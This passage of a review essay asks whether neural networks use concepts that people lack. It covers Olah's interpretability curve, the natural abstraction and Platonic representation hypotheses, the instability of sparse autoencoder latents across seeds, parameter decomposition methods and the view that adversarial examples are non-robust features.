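But if activations are real numbers, *Z* is infinite, and Cantor's theorem implies that nobody could number all its subsets, so some properties have no description. Suppose the describable properties are *P₁*, *P₂*, *P₃* and so on. Choose a different state for each, *s₁*, *s₂*, *s₃* and so on, and define a new property that each *sᵢ* has exactly when it lacks *Pᵢ*. The new property differs from *P₁* at *s₁*, from *P₂* at *s₂*, and from every other entry in the same way, so it isn't on the list. This definition doesn't count as a description in the language, because it relies on a complete list of what the language can describe,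 which the language itself can't define.

Pierucci and colleagues are right not to treat this as evidence about what real models use. The argument relies on only one fact about neural networks, that they have infinitely many possible states. The temperature of a room can also take infinitely many values, so those values have more properties than there are descriptions, but that is no reason to think a thermostat uses concepts that people can't grasp.

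Any property that a trained network computes can be written down. The network consists of a program and a list of weights, each stored to a limited number of digits, which is already a finite description. The instruction "run this network and check whether unit 4,107 exceeds 0.3" is therefore finite too. No such network could compute a property that has no finite description, because that would require weights with infinitely many digits.

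Pierucci and colleagues give a finite version of the argument for physical networks. If *Z* contains *N* states, it has *2ᴺ* properties. Each can in principle be described by listing the states that have it, but the list may be far too long to use. For example, a layer of 20 neurons, each either on or off, has about a million states, and nearly all its properties take about a million bits to specify, as much text as a novella.

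Even so, a network has to store the weights and biases it computes with. Another neuron that reads those 20 neurons needs 20 weights and a bias, which take up 336 bits at 16 bits each. It can therefore compute only a minute fraction of the properties, and any property it does compute can be described in 336 bits. By the same reasoning, a property computed by a network with a billion weights can be described in at most about 16 billion bits, which is far more than a person could take in. The property may also have a description short enough to grasp, but we can't find out by counting properties, because training doesn't pick them at random.

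Pierucci and colleagues add two more arguments of this kind. Universal approximation theorems show that large enough networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, whether or not people understand the function. Any two points in activation space also have a midpoint, so a model has a possible state halfway between its representations of love and of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, though people have no idea what would lie between them. They note that the midpoint matters only if the model uses it. These arguments show that a network could represent concepts people lack, which few would deny.

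### Useful concepts that people do not use

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) considers only concepts that help with prediction, so its argument bears more directly on trained networks. Freiesleben counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate about it. He imagines a network that must tell sweaters from shoes. The network could rely on their shapes, or on cues that people also notice, such as shoelaces. It could also rely on fine textures typical of sweaters, which predict well but people don't use, or on accidents of the data set, such as the background of the photographs.

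Engineers can reuse parts of a trained network for a new task, and Freiesleben takes the success of this transfer learning as evidence that networks don't rely only on accidents. A slight change to an image can make a classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon, and he takes such adversarial examples as evidence that networks don't rely only on human concepts. He speculates that there are "probably many more useful concepts humans do not use" than ones they do, because there are many ways to predict the same thing.

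This is plausible, but it is unclear how to count concepts. Thousands of slightly different measurements of texture might all help to identify sweaters, and they could be thousands of concepts or variants of one. Networks also may not learn every useful concept, because a network that already predicts well gains little from another cue. And people can often understand a concept they don't use, such as "a texture typical of sweaters". Freiesleben notes that human concepts change, since nobody had the concept of a smartphone a hundred years ago, and he leaves open whether people could understand the concepts that only networks use.

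### Clearer concepts, then stranger ones

Olah predicted that how closely a model's concepts match human ones depends on how capable the model is. Evan Hubinger (2019) described this prediction with a curve in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, and warned that he was giving his own interpretation of Olah's beliefs. Very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to interpret. Somewhat larger ones are harder, because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use confused ones instead. As models improve further, their concepts become clearer, until the models reach roughly human ability. Beyond that, Olah expected the concepts to stay crisp but become "quite alien".

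In the comments on the post, Olah called it "a pretty accurate description" of his views and explained what he meant by the downward slope. Asked about AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go better than any person, he said he could only speculate, but he thought it must use abstractions that human players don't have. He hoped that people could understand them with effort. He expected the abstractions beyond human level to be extremely useful to anyone who could internalise them, but to take more and more effort to understand.

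The evidence for the rising part of the curve came from image classifiers. Olah had found InceptionV1 more interpretable than the older and weaker AlexNet, and Bau and colleagues found more units that matched human concepts in deeper and wider networks. In a later comment on Hubinger's post, Daniel Filan doubted that this showed much. The classifiers' concepts looked close to human ones, he wrote, but researchers didn't know how the networks constructed them, and a wide enough search for images that strongly activate a unit turns up bizarre pictures that resemble nothing. He added that even familiar concepts may be hard to recover, just as neuroscientists struggle to find a person's everyday concepts in the brain's wiring.

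The fall in the curve was a conjecture, and where it begins is uncertain. "Human ability" is a single point on the curve only if all abilities rise together. Pierucci and colleagues cite Jakub Pachocki's remark that machine and human intelligence can't be compared on a single scale. A model might therefore use strange concepts in one subject and confused ones in another. Hubinger thought that the fall might depend on who was interpreting the model, and that people helped by other AI systems might understand its concepts for longer.

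Eliezer Yudkowsky made a stronger claim in *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay on why he expects advanced AI to be lethal. He thought the contents of GPT-3, a language model well below human ability in most respects, were very likely already too alien to translate well into human thought, even if researchers could work out what its numbers represented. On Olah's curve, a model like this would become easier to understand as it improved.

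Yudkowsky gave no measurements to support this, and researchers have since found directions in language models for sentiment, truth and refusal. These findings are evidence against the idea that almost nothing in such models would translate into human concepts. They are weaker evidence against the idea that much of it wouldn't, because researchers mostly look for distinctions they already know. Yudkowsky also says that none of the difficulties on his list is impossible to overcome in principle, and that human science might overcome them all with a hundred years and unlimited attempts. So his claim is compatible with people eventually understanding what such models contain.

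### Natural abstractions and human text

The natural abstraction hypothesis implies that capable systems should have many concepts in common with people. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, starts from the fact that most details of a physical system make no difference far away from it. To predict the speed of a sled, for example, we need a few quantities such as the slope and the friction, not the position of every molecule. Wentworth's post divides the hypothesis into three claims:

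- for most physical systems, a short summary can hold all the information that is relevant far away;
- these summaries are the abstractions people use in everyday thought and language;
- a wide variety of minds and machines learn approximately the same summaries.

The second claim matters most here, because the other two could be true of summaries that people have never used. Wentworth's statements of it vary in strength. In *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a brief outline, he claims that "most human concepts work this way". Even if so, many natural abstractions could still be concepts that people lack. The abstract of the 2021 post makes the stronger claim that the natural subsystems are exactly the objects and categories people recognise.

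The history of science counts against the stronger claim. Entropy and electric charge summarise physical systems extremely well, but for most of history nobody had either concept, and people may still lack others like them. People did eventually learn both, though, and they could plausibly learn a summary that is short and useful in many situations. The hypothesis therefore gives some reason to expect that people could learn a network's unfamiliar concepts, at least when those concepts describe the physical world.

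The mathematical work on the hypothesis doesn't settle whether the summaries match human concepts. *Natural Abstractions*, a detailed review of Wentworth's programme, separates the general hypothesis from his particular mathematical account of it and criticises the programme's progress so far. It formally proves several results, including the Telephone theorem, which concerns chains of variables in which each depends only on the one before. Far along such a chain, information is either passed on almost perfectly or lost. This helps explain why so little information survives at a distance, but it doesn't show whether people have words for what survives.

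A simpler reason to expect language models to overlap with human concepts is that tracking the distinctions writers draw helps predict what they will write next. Developers then train the models further on human instructions and preferences, which favours recognisable behaviour. But text also contains regularities that its writers don't notice. Pierucci and colleagues imagine a model that links a style of argument to a pattern of pronouns, a sequence of grammatical constructions and certain rare words. A writer could produce this pattern without having a concept of it. So a model trained on human text may still learn concepts that people lack, and this argument for overlap doesn't apply to networks trained on protein structures or on games they play against themselves.

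### Whether models converge

If separately trained models ended up with the same internal organisation, this would suggest that something outside them determined it. Huh, Cheung and colleagues argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They give three reasons. Fewer representations suit many tasks than suit a few, so a model that has to do more tasks has fewer options. Larger models are more likely to be able to express the best representation. Deep networks also tend towards simple solutions, which narrows the options further.

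They also offer a mathematical argument about models that learn which observations tend to occur together. If such a model learns perfectly, the similarity it assigns to two observations *a* and *b* is, up to a constant,

*log [P(a | b) / P(a)]*.

This quantity, the pointwise mutual information, measures how much more often *a* occurs near *b* than it does overall. If every event produced exactly one image and one caption, the probabilities would be the same for images as for captions, so a vision model and a language model would assign the same similarities. Huh and colleagues accept that real images and captions don't correspond so neatly. A caption can't convey everything about watching a solar eclipse, and it is hard to photograph "I believe in the freedom of speech".

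To test the hypothesis, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each image, they found the ten other images that a vision model placed nearest to it and the ten other captions that a language model placed nearest to its caption. They then measured how much the two lists overlapped. The overlap was greater for better language models but reached only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. They say they do not know whether a score of 0.16 indicates strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement with much left to explain.

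Later work has narrowed the claim considerably. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that some measures of similarity rise with a model's size even when there is no real similarity. Wider models get higher scores by chance on measures that compare the whole arrangement of points. Deeper models also score higher, because researchers usually report the best match between any two layers, and having more layers makes a high score by chance more likely. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the data so that images no longer went with their captions, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced.

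After this correction, the upward trend in global similarity largely disappeared. The correlation between language ability and one common global measure fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between language ability and the overlap of nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models' representations are converging on which things are near each other, but not on the overall arrangement or even the distances between neighbours. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

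Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that even this agreement is fine-grained. In a pool of only 1,024 items, an item's ten nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. When the researchers enlarged the pool to 15 million, the overlap between a vision model's ten nearest neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. For a photograph of a car, a vision model might find cars in the same pose, while a language model finds captions about the same make. Agreement remained stable when they counted the nearest 1% of the pool instead of the nearest ten. They conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but organise the details differently. If so, the best evidence for convergence concerns the broad categories that people are most likely to have words for. It provides little information about finer distinctions, where unfamiliar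 concepts might be more common.

### Why agreement is not understanding

Even if the models did converge, this wouldn't show that people understand what they converged on. Bees from different hives respond to the same ultraviolet patterns on flowers, but people can't see those patterns and needed instruments to discover them. Pierucci and colleagues argue that models could likewise arrive independently at a distinction that no human concept captures. If better models come closer to the real structure of the world, and people haven't discovered all of that structure, then the models might agree on something people have missed.

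Models can also develop similar representations for reasons unrelated to the world. Huh and colleagues mention that researchers often try to build systems that reason as people do, and that they favour designs that suit the available hardware. Either could make models more alike. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that some of the reported alignment may come from spurious correlations, and that alignment alone doesn't determine what a representation is about. It suggests looking at how a system uses the representation in a task.

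Including people in the comparison would help, and there is some evidence of this kind. Huh and colleagues reproduced a finding that language models arrange colours much as people perceive them, and found a similar arrangement by counting how often colours occur together in photographs, but people already had words for colours. Even if a network's features matched those in a human brain, people might still lack the corresponding concepts. Both brains and image classifiers use filters that detect edges at particular angles, yet people saw for millennia without any concept of such a filter.

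### Davidson on untranslatable concepts

The philosopher Donald Davidson questioned whether we can make sense of concepts that are wholly beyond us. In "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974), he assumed that a conceptual scheme, or way of conceptualising the world, goes with a language, so two schemes differ only if we can't translate one language into the other. If we couldn't translate some creatures' language at all, we would have to think that many of their sentences were true in order to think that they had a scheme of their own. But Davidson argued that we don't understand what it is for a sentence in another language to be true apart from translating it. On his view, evidence that we couldn't interpret the creatures' noises would also be evidence that the noises weren't speech.

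Davidson then considered languages that we could translate only in part. We can't find out what speakers believe without knowing what their words mean, or the reverse, so we have to start by assuming that their beliefs are mostly right. Where translation then breaks down, we could say that they have different concepts from ours, or that they have the same concepts but different beliefs. Davidson thought the evidence would never force us to conclude that their concepts are different.

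Nagel replied to Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) by imagining people whose minds never develop beyond the age of nine. They couldn't understand the theory of relativity, and a philosopher among them would be wrong to conclude from Davidson's argument that there was nothing more to understand. We might likewise be unable to understand concepts that some other mind has. This is a good objection to inferring what exists from what we could recognise, but it doesn't answer Davidson's question of how we would recognise a concept that we couldn't translate.

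Davidson's argument doesn't apply directly to units in a network, because researchers don't find these units by interpreting speech. They can change a unit's activation and measure the effect on the output without attributing beliefs or true sentences to the network. His argument therefore gives us no reason to deny that a network contains units whose effects we can measure but whose content we can't state. But if someone calls such a unit a concept, Davidson could ask what makes it a concept rather than just a cause of the output, given that we can't say what it means.

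His remarks on partial translation apply better to language models, because these models write in our languages and we can already interpret many of their units. If a unit resisted description, researchers could partly explain it by how it relates to neighbouring units that they can interpret. They also wouldn't need a single word for it. Russian has separate basic words for lighter and darker blue, and English speakers easily understand the difference without them. This gives us some reason to expect that people will be able to understand a language model's odd concepts, even if they are unfamiliar. The argument applies much less to a network that predicts protein structures, because it shares no language with us.

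## Definitions that leave people out, and whether they yield one set of units

To ask how many of a network's concepts people share, we need a way to say what those concepts are. A model-centred definition needs a procedure for finding them in the network, and researchers have proposed several. These procedures may not give the same units, because they optimise different things.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique (no other set would do instead), complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (its units can't be divided into smaller ones). They are unsure whether language models have such a set.

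### Neurons in a larger network

Elhage and colleagues' working definition of a feature is a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. Such a network usually doesn't exist. To apply the definition to a language model, researchers would have to train larger versions of the model, several at each size to check that the result was reliable, and then look for dedicated neurons. To recognise a dedicated neuron, they would have to judge that it responds to only one property, which requires already knowing whether "red cube", for example, is one property or a combination of two.

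The definition also doesn't specify how large the network must be. A small network might have one neuron for red things and another for cubes. A larger one might have a neuron for red cubes, and a far larger one might have a neuron for each picture in its training data. If the set of dedicated neurons stopped changing as networks grew, we could take the final set as the features. Researchers have studied an easier version of this question with SAEs, because the size of an SAE's dictionary is simple to vary.

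### What a sparse autoencoder minimises

An SAE turns a list of *n* activations, *x*, into a list of *m* latent activations, *f*, where *m* is usually much larger than *n*. It then rebuilds *x* from *f* as closely as it can:

*f = σ(Ex + e)*,  *x̂ = Df + d*.

The encoder, *E* and *e*, determines how active each latent is. The function *σ* prevents these values from falling below zero and makes most of them exactly zero. The decoder has a direction for each latent, which is one column of *D*, and adds up these directions in proportion to how active the latents are. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

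*‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)*,

averaged over a large body of text. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty for activity among the latents, and *λ* sets how heavily it counts.

The penalty varies between SAE designs. In the original ReLU design, *S* is the sum of the latents' activations. TopK SAEs keep only the *k* most active latents, so they need no penalty. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent and penalize the number of latents above their thresholds.

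We could define features as the latents that minimise this loss. This definition doesn't refer to people, and researchers can apply it, unlike the one about larger networks. But they have to choose the size of the dictionary and the form and weight of the penalty, and the network doesn't determine these choices.

Even after researchers have chosen a loss, it may not have a single best solution. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in their position paper *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that reconstruction error alone can't determine the latents. If an encoder and decoder rebuild the activations well, researchers can mix the latents in any reversible way and have the decoder undo the mixing first, and the error will be exactly the same. One solution might have one latent for speech and another for music, while an equally accurate solution has two latents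 that each blend speech and music.

The sparsity penalty rules out many of these blends because they would usually keep more latents active, but Joshi and colleagues note that several sparse solutions can still have similar losses. Mathematical results guarantee a unique answer under certain conditions, such as enough independent variation in the data. If the sentiment of a text always changed together with its topic, for instance, we could not separate the two using the data.

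### Twenty pictures of eggs and cubes

Suppose a network has to name the object in a picture, and the object is always a red egg, a blue egg, a red cube or a blue cube. A researcher records the activations of a ten-neuron layer for twenty pictures, five of each kind. Colour and shape account for most of the differences between these activations. The layer also represents details that help a little, such as how furry or translucent the surface is.

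The researcher could describe the activations with at least three codes. A property code has one direction for shape and one for colour, with positive values for red and negative values for blue. An object-type code has a direction for each of the four kinds of object. A single-picture code has a direction for each picture.

We can compare descriptions by the principle of minimum description length, under which the best one takes the fewest bits, including the bits for any dictionary it relies on. If each number takes 16 bits, a direction in a layer of ten neurons takes 160 bits.

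| Code | Directions in the dictionary | Active per picture | Bits per picture | Total bits, with dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Properties | 2 | 2 | 2 | 360 |
| Object types | 4 | 1 | 2 | 680 |
| Single pictures | 20 | 1 | 4.3 | 3,286 |

The property code is the shortest because it stores the fewest directions. The single-picture code is longer than a plain list of all the activations, which would take 3,200 bits. But the property code has the most active entries, so it would rank last if we counted only those.

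An SAE's loss does not penalise the number of directions in its dictionary. An SAE with twenty latents could use one for each of twenty pictures and reconstruct every picture perfectly with a single active latent, so the loss would reward memorisation.

With four latents, it would favour the object types. Latents can't have negative activations, so a property code would also need four of them, for red, blue, egg and cube, and two would be active for every picture. The ReLU design's penalty favours the object types too. If colour and shape are at right angles and each has a strength of 1, the activations of the two property latents add up to 2, while the one object-type latent has an activation of √2, or about 1.4.

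Counting bits doesn't always favour properties either. The two shorter codes leave out details such as furriness, so keeping those details requires a correction for each picture. Suppose blue eggs are furrier than we would expect from their colour and shape alone. The object-type code can account for this and so needs shorter corrections. Its dictionary takes 320 more bits, so to be shorter overall it has to save more than 16 bits per picture over twenty pictures, but only a little more than one over 320 pictures. The best code therefore depends on how much data we have and how much detail we want to keep.

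Suppose we wrote the network's weights ourselves so that the next layer read colour and shape separately. We would know that colour and shape were the network's variables, and we would want a definition of "feature" to pick them out. Definitions based on sparsity or bits might not do so, because both measures depend only on the activations, and the same activations could feed into many different computations.

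### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

Parameter decomposition looks for units in the weights, since these determine what the network computes. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced one version, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition. The method splits the network's full list of weights into components that add up to the original, and aims for the shortest description of the components that the network uses on each input. For each input, it estimates how much each component matters to the output. It then trains the most important components to reproduce the output alone, with a penalty that keeps each component simple.

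This is computationally demanding because every component is as large as the whole network. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes a less demanding successor, Stochastic Parameter Decomposition, which works with the simplest possible pieces of each weight matrix. It also learns to predict which pieces matter, so researchers don't have to decide in advance how many do.

The latest version is adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD, which Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) present in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. It approximates each weight matrix as a sum:

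*W ≈ Σ u꜀v꜀ᵀ*.

Each piece measures how far the incoming activations point along one direction, *v꜀*, and writes a proportional amount along another, *u꜀*. For every token (a word or part of a word), a second network gives each piece an importance *g* between 0 and 1. If *g* is 0, removing all or part of the piece should not change the output, whichever other unimportant pieces are removed with it. To enforce this, VPD multiplies each piece by a number between *g* and 1 during training. It chooses some numbers at random and others to change the output as much as possible.

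This requirement excludes memorisation. Someone could invent a separate piece for each of the twenty pictures and call only that piece important for that picture. The output would be right with the other nineteen pieces switched off, but the requirement also covers cases in which some of them are switched on, and their contributions would then make the output wrong.

Even so, VPD might not find colour and shape in a network we built to use them. If the two are at right angles and equally strong, we can split the same weights into one piece that distinguishes red cubes from blue eggs and another that distinguishes red eggs from blue cubes. Each picture then needs only one piece, because the other has no effect on it. If we split the weights into a colour piece and a shape piece instead, each picture would need both. VPD minimises the number of important pieces, so it would favour the first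 split.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. About 10,000 pieces remained in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each position in a text. The original model had a prediction loss of 2.71. The loss was 2.72 with all the pieces switched on and 3.02 with only the most important ones. The original model had reached a loss of 3.02 after 8% of its training.

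The pieces also failed the harshest tests. An adversary given 20 steps to search for a damaging combination of unimportant pieces changed the model's predictions moderately, but one given 320 steps ruined them. Bushnaq and colleagues think complete robustness may be too much to ask, since an adversary can exploit random noise in barely used parts of the network. They say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness a good decomposition needs.

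There is a similar choice about how large a unit should be. A mechanism may involve several weight matrices, so Bushnaq and colleagues also devised a way to group pieces into larger components, again by minimising description length:

*Σ sᵢ(log₂ k + αrᵢ)*.

Here *k* is the number of components, *sᵢ* is how often component *i* is important, *rᵢ* is the number of pieces it contains, and the researcher chooses *α*. The first term measures the description length needed to specify which components are important on each input, and the second measures the length needed to describe their contents.

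For two single pieces that are important equally often, the method merges them if

*α < (c / (1 − c)) × (log₂ k) / 2*,

where *c* is the probability that one is important when the other is. With 10,000 components and *α* = 1, it merges two pieces that coincide more than 13% of the time. With *α* = 10, they must coincide more than 60% of the time. Bushnaq and colleagues include the second cost because they assume that longer descriptions are harder for people to understand. Human understanding thus has some influence on where one unit ends and the next begins, although no unit has to match a human concept.

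### Units defined by what they do

Another approach defines a unit by its causal role. Joshi and colleagues begin with a permissive, purely geometric definition, in which a feature is any subspace of a layer's representation, such as a direction or a plane. Researchers then have to test experimentally whether a given feature means anything. Because so many subspaces qualify as features, the important question is which causal claims researchers can support.

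Joshi and colleagues sort interpretability claims using Judea Pearl's ladder of causation. The bottom rung covers associations, such as a latent's tendency to be active when a model refuses a request. The middle rung covers the effects of interventions, such as a change in how often the model refuses after researchers ablate the latent. The top rung covers counterfactuals, such as what the model would have done with a particular prompt if the latent had been inactive. They examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that readers could take about half of them to be stronger than the evidence allowed.

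Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, give a more specific account for SAE latents. They identify a latent with the direction its encoder reads and the direction its decoder writes. From the model's weights, they work out which input tokens would activate the latent and which output tokens it makes more likely. They also work out how the latent affects attention, which moves information between positions in a text. A latent can change which other positions a given position draws information from, or how strongly later positions attend to it. Such a latent may have a precise role without corresponding to any recognisable word.

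To check some of these predictions, the researchers set latents to zero and left the rest of the model unchanged. They chose latents in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B whose weights pointed to a coherent group of output tokens, such as "freezer", "ice" and "cold", and compared each with a latent of matched size that was active at the same position but had no such group. Zeroing the chosen latent had a larger effect on its main token in 88 to 100% of the pairs, depending on the layer, and the typical effect was many times larger.

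A definition by causal role would exclude latents that have little causal effect, such as those Menon and colleagues found in their formal-language experiments. But it doesn't guarantee a unique set of units, because Liu and Deng start from the latents of a particular SAE, and another SAE might divide the same effects among different latents. Joshi and colleagues point out more generally that an intervention can show that one component is sufficient to change a behaviour, but others may be too.

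### The same data with a different seed

An SAE starts with random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. If SAEs recovered a network's own units, SAEs trained with different seeds should find the same latents, apart from their order. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to a change of seed, based on only two seeds.

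Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found much less agreement. They trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on one layer of the small language model Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They then paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other so as to maximize the overall cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They counted a latent as shared if pairing by encoder directions and pairing by decoder directions gave it the same partner, each with a similarity of at least 0.7.

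Only 42% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on the larger model Llama 3 8B, 30% were. Adding more seeds produced matches for more latents, but slowly. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs of Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight. Larger dictionaries reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. ReLU SAEs overlapped more than TopK ones, which may help explain why earlier studies had found more overlap.

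Some of the latents that appeared in only one SAE were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description accurately predicted where it was active. The latent paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of just 0.10. A clear description therefore doesn't show that a latent belongs to a canonical set.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) examined what the unshared latents contribute. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on a middle layer of GPT-2. They counted a latent as stable if a similar one appeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and as unstable if one appeared in at most 5%. About 52% of the latents were stable and 10% unstable. The unstable latents were active less than half as often as the stable ones and tended to respond to superficial patterns,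 such as particular strings of letters or punctuation.

To measure how much each group mattered, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one, which roughly compensated for the difference in activity. Removing the stable latents still did far more harm to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions. So a second SAE would probably recover most of what matters in the first one, even if many of the rarer latents were different.

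The directions of the unstable latents changed with the seed, but together they lay in much the same region of activation space. To show how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial activations from 100 known directions in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty were spread throughout the space, and SAEs recovered them almost perfectly whatever the seed. The other twenty lay in a single plane, and the latents that SAEs found there reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The SAEs found the same plane but divided it differently, much as we can divide the plane of colour and shape in different ways. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that this explains every unstable latent in a real model.

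More training reduced the share of unstable latents, but about 8% were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. ReLU SAEs had almost no unstable latents, but at a similar level of sparsity they reconstructed the activations less accurately. Reproducibility is therefore not enough to identify the best decomposition, since a researcher can increase it by accepting a worse reconstruction.

Reproducibility is still a useful test. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Automated interpretation gave some of the latents high scores, but very few latents were stable, so checking reproducibility revealed a problem that was not apparent from the descriptions.

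These studies mostly compare directions, but two latents with similar directions may still have different effects if they are active on different inputs. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends also testing whether ablating each latent in a matched pair changes the output in the same way. In the image model DINOv2, a larger share of pairs passed this test in layer 11 than in layer 6, so agreement between seeds may also depend on the layer.

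### Larger and smaller dictionaries

If SAEs approached a complete list of atomic units as they grew, larger ones would eventually add nothing new. Leask and colleagues tested this with eight SAEs of 768 to 98,304 latents, all trained on one layer of GPT-2 Small, and two SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" uses stitching, which copies latents from a larger sparse autoencoder (SAE) into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the latent carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it got worse, the latent repeated information that the smaller SAE already had, and could be swapped with its counterparts there. Both results were common. The SAE with 1,536 latents had 657 without a close match in the SAE with 768, including one for the phrase "make sure". This shows that the smaller SAEs were incomplete. The larger ones may have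 been too, because the reconstruction error was still falling at the largest size.

Leask and colleagues tested whether the latents were atomic by training a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four to rebuild each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs about the same size as the meta-SAE.

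Leask and colleagues conclude that larger SAEs combine simpler units because doing so lowers the sparsity penalty, as it does with the object types in the egg example. This is plausible, but the meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variation in the decoder directions, leaving much of the difference between latents unexplained. And even if we can describe Einstein as a famous German scientist, the network may use a separate unit for him when it recalls facts that apply to no one else. To settle this, researchers would need to test how the network uses the latent, as well as how its direction decomposes into simpler ones.

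VPD did better when Bushnaq and colleagues varied the size of its dictionary. They gave it between half and four times as many pieces as in their main experiment, and the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, on a slightly different count from before. They compared it with transcoders, relatives of SAEs that imitate what a layer computes, in which the number of latents in use grew roughly in line with dictionary size. In one type of transcoder, 57% of the latents in a dictionary of about 4,000 had more than one close match in a dictionary of 32,000, which suggests that those latents had split.

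But even if the number of pieces stays constant, the pieces themselves can differ. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with different seeds, the average similarity between a piece and its closest match in another run was 0.52 for reading directions and 0.48 for writing directions, up from about 0.13 before training. The same type of transcoder, trained in the usual way, reached 0.81. VPD was thus more consistent than the transcoder across dictionary sizes but less consistent across seeds. A canonical set of units would have to be consistent across both, and neither method has produced one.

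### What remains of the fundamental units

Bereska and Gavves define features as a network's fundamental units, which leaves open what the units are but assumes that there is one set of them. If several sets are equally good, "the fundamental units, whatever they are" doesn't refer to anything definite until someone specifies a method, a dictionary size and a criterion for choosing between solutions. The share of a network's features that people can understand would also be undefined until then. SAEs trained from two different seeds might give similar percentages even if their latents differ, but an SAE with one latent for red and another for cubes could give a different percentage from an SAE with a latent for every picture.

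Better methods might still find canonical units, but on this evidence a model-centred definition can't assume that they exist. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have a range of equally faithful decompositions. They reason that networks learn so easily partly because many good solutions exist, and that there may likewise be many good ways to decompose a network.

One response is to treat as real only what all equally good decompositions share. In GPT-2, this would include the stable latents and some regions of activation space that SAEs find repeatedly but divide differently. In the egg example, it would include the plane of colour and shape but no particular pair of axes within it. These shared structures are coarser than the units researchers had hoped for, but they still don't depend on human concepts.

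Another reply, following Williams and colleagues, is to judge a decomposition by its purpose, so that several can be useful. The object-type code may not show how the egg network works inside, but if the network treats all red cubes alike, a tester can check four kinds of object instead of every possible picture. Even the single-picture code would suit facts that a network has memorised, such as celebrities' birthdays.

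Joshi and colleagues suggest that how uniquely the units must be determined depends on the task. Classifying inputs only requires preserving the boundaries between classes. Steering may require identifying only the right subspace, while changing a single piece of knowledge may require identifying the individual units within it. Paulo and Belrose likewise regard an SAE's latents as a practical way to divide up activation space, and Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes to find the best one for their task.

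This reply works well for researchers who have a particular task and a way to measure success, but it is less useful to those who want a complete list of features as a safety check. A latent that would have alarmed them might appear with one seed and not with another. In GPT-2, the unstable latents had little effect on average, but an average over ordinary text is weak evidence about a unit that matters only in rare situations.

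## Controlled experiments on features people do not use

Without an agreed list of a network's units, researchers can't count the ones that have no counterpart in human thought. They can still test whether any exist by preparing the data so that a network can succeed only by using something people don't use. If the network succeeds, at least one exists, though the experiment doesn't isolate it.

### Training on images with the wrong labels

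An attacker creates an adversarial example, such as the panda mistaken for a gibbon, by using a network's weights to work out how to change each pixel slightly. Researchers had tended to treat these images as malfunctions, caused by overfitting or by the odd geometry of high-dimensional spaces. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) proposed that the changes alter real patterns in the image that help to tell dogs from cats but that people don't notice.

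They define a feature as any function that assigns a number to an image, which is the most permissive of the definitions that Elhage and colleagues later weighed. They then single out the useful ones. Suppose there are two classes, with labels *y* = 1 and *y* = −1. A feature *f* is useful if it correlates with the label, so that on average

*y · f(x) ≥ ρ*, for some *ρ* above zero.

It is robust if it stays useful when an attacker makes the most damaging small change *δ* to each image:

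*min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ≥ γ*, again on average, for some *γ* above zero.

A non-robust feature is useful but fails the second condition. Ordinary training optimizes only for accuracy, so it does not favor robust features.

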